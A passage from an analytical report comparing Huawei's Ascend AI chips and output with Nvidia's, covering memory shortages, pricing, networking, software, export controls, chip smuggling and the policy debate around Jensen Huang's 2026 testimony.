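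Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, when rival Chinese designers will want more of it. It also assumes that finishing a chip takes five months from the start of its memory wafer, and that production reaches SemiAnalysis's wafer figures only at the end of each year. The last two assumptions alone cut Huawei's estimated domestic output for 2026 by a factor of four. The figure of 9 depends on the memory in Nvidia's unfinished Rubin Ultra, which could be anywhere from 192 GB to 1 TB. Over the whole range of uncertainty, though, the gap stays above 20 times.

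By memory bandwidth, the gap is smaller: 71 times in 2026 and 32 times in 2028.

Epoch AI also tried assumptions that favour Huawei. If smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as Huawei got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. If China's whole memory industry expanded very fast through 2030, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at least 13 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

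### The Ascend 950 and Nvidia's B300

The 950PR and the 950DT use the same logic dies, but the 950DT has faster memory, which suits it to decode and training. In the table, a PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second, and a TFLOPS is a trillion.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | 2 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
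| Approximate price | $11,900 | $37,300 | $40,000 |
| Arithmetic per $1,000 | 168 TFLOPS | 54 TFLOPS | 338 TFLOPS |
| Bandwidth per $1,000 | 134 GB/s | 107 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

Epoch AI assumed in this comparison that a 950DT would cost about $20,000, which made the two chips equal in bandwidth per dollar. Prices have since jumped, which Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) attributed to the cost of HBM. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT card in September, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The 950PR's price rose from about 60,000 yuan early in the year to more than 80,000, according to Wallstreetcn's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026).

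At these quoted prices, a B300 offers about six times as much arithmetic and nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar as a 950DT, though buyers may negotiate. Because chips are scarce and Chinese companies can't legally buy B300s for use in China, Huawei can charge more than it otherwise could.

Huawei's 950DT does 8-bit arithmetic half as fast as Nvidia's 2022 H100 and has similar bandwidth. It is also slower at arithmetic than Huawei's 910C, which has larger dies. McGuire takes this as a sign that SMIC is struggling and that TSMC may have made most or all of the 910C's dies.

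### A faster roadmap

In September 2025 Xu promised the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 for the fourth quarter of 2028 (Fortune, 2025). A year later Huawei moved the 960 forward. David Wang, another rotating chairman, said the 960DT would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The 960DT will have 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, 2.4 times the bandwidth of the 950DT (ServerNews, *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти*, 2026). Huawei still plans the 970 for 2028.

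The earlier date affects Epoch AI's forecast that Nvidia's lead in peak arithmetic would grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. That figure is the ratio of the Nvidia Rubin's 35 PFLOPS to the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. If the 960DT appears on time and doubles the 950's speed, as Huawei plans, the gap will be about 9 times, which is still wider than today's.

However, a chip's launch date is a poor guide to how many Huawei will make. Huawei plans to introduce the 960DT only months after it starts delivering the 950DT in quantity, and each 960DT needs twice as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the larger version of the 950DT. As long as HBM supply limits production, Huawei will make fewer chips in total if it switches to the 960DT.

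### Linking thousands of chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips in one rack, and any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs in the same way across 16 racks, but at less than half the speed per chip. Its newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. A full SuperPoD has about the same peak performance as 17 racks of Nvidia B300s, or about 1,200 chips.

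Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in systems of this kind. They suit "mixture of experts" models, which consist of many specialised parts and use only a few for each piece of text. Spreading the parts over thousands of chips gives the model more total memory and bandwidth and reduces each chip's workload.

Larger systems are harder to connect and run, though. Huawei can't give 8,192 chips full-speed links to one another, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and 8 groups in a SuperPoD. Data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested, so performance depends on whether software can keep most of the traffic local. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network, but not how fast data crosses the whole system when every chip is busy. Thousands of optical links also use power and break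 down. Huxiu reports that Huawei's next system replaces 48,000 optical modules with 5,500 larger ones, saving more than 550 kilowatts by Huawei's own comparison.

According to AsiaOne, Wang said that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 such systems to over 370 customers and that its largest clusters could support a million chips. The million-chip figure is the limit of the network design, and would be two-thirds of all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Linking chips can reduce the time they spend waiting for data, but it doesn't increase the number Huawei can make.

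### CANN and the problem of training

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, McGuire notes. Based on its specifications, it should reach about 80%. Immature software probably explains some of the difference, and the chip's memory and connections may also contribute.

Training a model is harder than running a finished one, because thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks, and one fault can hold up the rest. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help. According to Epoch AI, the team couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

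Ascend chips have become easier to program since then. Earlier Ascends required a programming style that did not fit code written for Nvidia's chips, but the 950 adds hardware for the style CUDA uses. Huawei has also committed to opening CANN's code to outside developers and giving them computing power. In September 2026 DeepSeek released tools that let programmers use the same Python commands on Nvidia and Ascend chips, Huxiu reports, although moving a whole model still takes tuning and testing. Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, argues that CUDA matters less to leading laboratories than it did two years ago, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). HiSilicon has an interest in that conclusion, but DeepSeek's tools give the claim some support. Wang put the number of active Ascend developers at 5,270 a month, which is small for a platform meant to replace CUDA.

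The best public evidence from 2026 concerns running models rather than training them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for the year. But the same article reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips. A frontier model trained entirely on Ascends would be much stronger evidence that the software gap is closing.

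### Other designers and the Chinese market

Huawei's strongest domestic rival is Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer. Its new chip, the 690, has two dies, 196 GB of HBM3 and more than 700 TFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic, according to a brokerage note cited by Wallstreetcn. That would be about 70% of an H100's speed and more than the Ascend 950's. The brokerage says mass production began in early 2026, but Reuters' sources said in September that the chip had not yet been released. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer, now plans to deliver 100,000 chips this year to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, double its earlier plan. Alibaba and Baidu design chips for themselves.

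Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of domestic AI computing power, which leaves only about 20% for China's other AI chip designers together. If Huawei's share holds in 2026, all Chinese designers combined will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, still under 5% of Nvidia's output.

*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI servers to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip suppliers would have 56%, and chips designed by Chinese internet companies would have the remaining 23%. Morgan Stanley thinks the Chinese market could reach 646 billion yuan (about $96 billion) by 2030, The Straits Times reports. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan also argues that Huawei's packaging, networking and software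 are narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia.

Xu said in September 2026 that, based on the data available to Huawei, Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China. Xu didn't give a market share or explain the method, but the claim is plausible because Nvidia can sell so little there. Washington bans the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, and Beijing discourages companies from buying the weaker ones. Huxiu reports that licensed H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, which is less than $890 million. Huawei could match that amount by selling about 24,000 950DT cards at September's prices.

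This market share shows what Chinese customers can get, since they can't freely choose between an Ascend and a B300. It also leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that Huawei had sold out of the 910C by August, but that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. According to ServerNews, Xu concedes that Chinese chips are weaker than imported ones but recommends them because their supply is assured.

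The protected market could still help Huawei catch up later. Customers who have to use Ascends find faults in CANN and write software for it. Nvidia warned its investors in August that its exclusion from China was helping competitors win customers and developers.

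## What executives, officials and scholars conclude, and what export controls do

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that shutting Nvidia out of China makes Huawei stronger. In April 2025 he told reporters that China was "right behind us" and that Huawei was one of the world's most formidable technology companies. That May, he told investors that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry" and that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). By the autumn he was calling China "nanoseconds behind" the US.

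Huang made the same case to two House committees on 1 December 2026. He argued that if American suppliers have to stay out of China, Huawei gets a protected market in which to build its scale, technology and standards. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G". Huawei became the largest seller of 5G network equipment while the US had no big maker of its own.

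Huang accepts some limits. In his prepared remarks to the Senate two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), he also agreed that strong licensing rules are needed.

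Nvidia and its opponents in this argument both have a lot of money at stake, so their arguments have to be judged on their merits, not on the authority of the people making them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China", and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use those chips.

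### How well Huang's argument holds up

"Nanoseconds" understates the gap in hardware, given how far Huawei's Ascend 950 trails Nvidia's B300. McGuire rejects the phrase in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, though he worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, which introduced many of the export controls. According to Wallstreetcn, Huang himself told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a severe shortage of computing power forces Chinese AI companies to design more efficient models. Such a shortage suggests that China is more than nanoseconds behind in chips, though the gap in AI models could still be small.

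The 5G comparison also has a weak point. Huawei could make enough 5G equipment to sell around the world, but it can't yet make enough Ascend chips for China, and buyers in most other countries can choose Nvidia.

A better argument is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market. But Huawei is short of memory and wafers, not customers, so the protection mostly raises the price of its Ascend chips. The extra money and users help Huawei over several years, whereas Chinese AI developers would benefit from Nvidia's chips immediately. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so a million H200s would more than double the computing power that China gets from Huawei in 2026.

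Huang's argument also depends on China continuing to buy Nvidia's chips. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia told investors Chinese restrictions kept it from selling all the H200s it had licences for, and that it took a $0.4 billion charge on H200s in the first half of its financial year. In autumn 2026, during a brief change of leadership, Nvidia announced it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, despite having US approval.

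### Why estimates of the gap differ

Other people who know the industry have given very different figures:

| Who | When | China's lag | In what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris Chang, TSMC's founder | 2021 | At least five years | Manufacturing |
| Morris Chang | 2021 | One to two years | Logic design |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | June 2025 | At most two years | Chip design |
| Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder | June 2025 | One generation | A single chip |
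| Jensen Huang | Autumn 2025 | "Nanoseconds" | Chipmaking |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Three to four years | Performance per chip |

Chang and Sacks roughly agree about design, although they spoke four years apart and drew opposite lessons. Sacks wanted the US to sell more chips abroad so that Huawei wouldn't win those customers, while Chang said in 2023 that he supported American efforts to slow China down. A chip from a design team two years behind Nvidia's will be more than two years behind if SMIC has to make it.

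Taiwan's government has treated the lead as needing protection. In June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list, so Taiwanese companies need a licence to supply them.

According to *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls* (Lim, 2025), Huawei's founder, Ren, thinks chip packaging and open-source design can make up for what the controls take away. He also said the US had exaggerated Huawei's achievements, though Huawei has good reason to play them down to avoid alarming Washington.

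### Chipmaking and national power

Gregory Allen, who wrote CSIS's study of the Mate 60 Pro, takes Huawei's progress seriously but still thinks controls are worth having. In a March 2025 paper on DeepSeek and Huawei, he reported that Huawei had used intermediaries to get more than two million Ascend dies from TSMC. If so, some apparent Chinese progress came from a failure to enforce the controls. TSMC dies were later found inside Huawei's Ascend 910C, which supports his account. Weak enforcement explains less about Huawei's phone chips, which SMIC makes.

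The historian Chris Miller explains in *Chip War* (2022) that the lead is so hard to close because a few firms handle each difficult step, and these firms have decades of practice and depend on one another. He estimated that a fully domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips would take China more than a decade and cost over a trillion dollars. Events since then have mostly fit his account. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China and made HBM scarce there, but they haven't stopped SMIC from making 7 nm-class chips or Chinese laboratories from training good models.

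Allen and Miller write about who can make chips, while the political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes about what makes a country powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that inventing a technology, or dominating the industry that makes it, matters less in the long run than spreading it through the whole economy. In the 1980s, Japan overtook the US in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. In Ding's account, the US stayed ahead because it trained far more people to use computers and put them to work in many more industries.

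So China could fall short in chipmaking and still gain a great deal from AI if its factories, hospitals and offices adopted it widely. It could also build a first-rate chip industry and gain less than expected if adoption were slow, and Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them. Chips still matter under his theory, because running AI in every workplace takes a great many of them.

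### Whether controls speed China up or slow it down

In another CSIS report, *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argue that the controls have mainly helped Beijing. They note that the Chinese government urged companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but the companies preferred foreign ones because they were better. Once Washington could cut off foreign supplies at any time, buying Chinese became a sensible precaution. New chips and machines need customers who will put up with their faults while engineers fix them, and subsidies alone had not produced enough such customers.

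The report's strongest figures are for chipmaking tools. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 10–15% before the allies tightened controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. In two important steps, etching and depositing thin films, it reached 40% in 2025. At least nine Chinese AI chip companies have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 chips.

Beijing is also promoting domestic chips. It launched a $47 billion chip fund, its third, in May 2024 and has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, according to *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. Mueller, who wrote the article and directs the Internet Governance Project, concludes that the US is building the rival it fears. According to CSIS, Beijing has also told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027 and is considering a cap on imports of advanced AI chips.

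But this drive is older than the controls. Beijing began its biggest push in 2014 and 2015, four years before the US put Huawei on the Entity List, and has since invested about $150 billion of public money. It wanted Chinese firms to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025, but they supplied about 30%. China would probably have kept trying to replace Nvidia even without the controls. The missed target suggests, though, that money wasn't enough, which supports the CSIS argument about customers.

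Market shares can also rise without any technical progress. Suppose Chinese firms supply 30 of every 100 machines that factories buy, and the US then blocks 40 of the foreign ones. Chinese firms now supply 30 of the remaining 60, so their share rises from 30% to 50% without their making any more machines. CSIS also thinks the gains in tools probably come mostly from factories making older kinds of chip, and cites SMIC's 28 nm production as an example.

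Huawei's phones provide the clearest evidence that export controls slow China down. Its Kirin 9000 chip of October 2020 was made on TSMC's 5 nm process, then the best in the world. US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC weeks earlier. Six years later, Huawei's newest Kirin appears to use SMIC's N+3 process, which is still about a fifth less dense than TSMC's 5 nm. Without the controls, Huawei could presumably have moved to TSMC's later processes, as Apple did. The controls also slow China down in memory, since CXMT can't yet replace the Korean HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the ban.

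Controls can therefore increase China's effort and still reduce what it achieves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they lead China to spend 50% more on chipmaking, but each yuan buys only half as much progress because engineers have to reinvent machines they could otherwise have bought. China would then make 1.5 × 0.5, or 75%, of the progress it would have made without controls. It would be more self-sufficient but further behind. If China develops its own EUV machines, the years spent reinventing tools will start to increase the progress each yuan buys, and the controls may then seem to have delayed China but created a permanent competitor.

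What the US restricts also matters. Huang's argument applies directly to a ban on Nvidia's chips, because that ban gives Huawei customers. The argument has little force against a ban on EUV machines or HBM, because Huawei would have the protected market with or without that ban, and the ban would leave it with fewer chips to sell. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's lead, ABC News reports.

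### The computing gap and the smuggled chips

Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's, but this ratio doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, because China also has Nvidia chips and Nvidia sells to the whole world. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counted installed machines instead, and found that the US had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China about 15%, so the US had five times as much. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners are often secretive, so the true ratio could be quite different.

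Lennart Heim, a co-author then at the research organisation RAND, argued in May 2025 that good Chinese models don't prove that this gap is harmless. A laboratory can train one excellent model with a modest number of chips, especially if it uses them cleverly. It needs far more chips to serve hundreds of millions of users or run many experiments at once, and Heim expected the American advantage to show there.

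Nanos and colleagues believe that at least 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, so that much power could run about 1.1 million of them. If the chips were all B300s, at around 2 kilowatts each, they would equal about 2.6 million H100s. Either total is more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, although the smuggled chips may have built up over several years.

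Public records support only part of this. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, that is about 220,000 chips, or 0.44 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis believes the largest flow is re-exports from the US, but it shares the details only with paying clients.

Huang used to say confidently that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China (CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*, 2026). Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre in late November 2026. On 3 December, Huang told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's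 *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had not acknowledged this before. He maintains that Nvidia never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer who was diverting them.

Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data-centre owners there who signed up Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. If China loses access to Nvidia chips through these countries, it will depend more on Huawei, and Huawei's shortage of memory will matter more.

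### How opinion moved from 2019 to 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes how the first Trump administration mostly targeted individual companies. When Huawei lost access to TSMC's manufacturing in 2020, even Huawei seemed to think it would have no more advanced chips. Huawei's Richard Yu said that August that the Kirin 9000 might be the last of the company's high-end line.

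The Mate 60 Pro overturned that view in 2023. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, called its processor "deeply concerning" (Xie, *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue*, 2023). Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis and the analyst Doug O'Laughlin suggested that moving from phone chips to AI chips might be easier than policymakers thought (Zhang and Schneider, *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, 2023).

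Officials soon played down the breakthrough. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, called SMIC's process "low-yield" in March 2024, the South China Morning Post reported. A month later Raimondo said that Huawei's chip was "years behind what we have" (Hawkins and Diaz, *Huawei’s 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is ‘years behind what we have’*, 2024). A chip can be both worrying and years behind, but officials who had written the controls had a reason to stress that it was behind.

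In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. R1 showed what Chinese engineers could do with limited hardware, and many people concluded that the export controls had failed. But DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips, so R1 gave almost no evidence about whether China could make its own chips.

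In June 2025, the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Representative Ami Bera called this "a surprisingly small number", according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Huawei's September roadmap gave those sceptical of China's progress better evidence, because it showed that the next Ascend chip would be slower at arithmetic than the 910C. The Shenzhen EUV prototype, reported in December, was evidence against the sceptics' view.

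In 2026 the memory shortage strengthened the case that Huawei can't soon match Nvidia's output, though LogicFolding and the earlier launch date for the Ascend 960 were further evidence that the company will keep improving. Few specialists now doubt that China can make advanced chips, but specialists disagree about how many it can make and whether it will have EUV machines before its rivals have moved too far ahead for that to matter.
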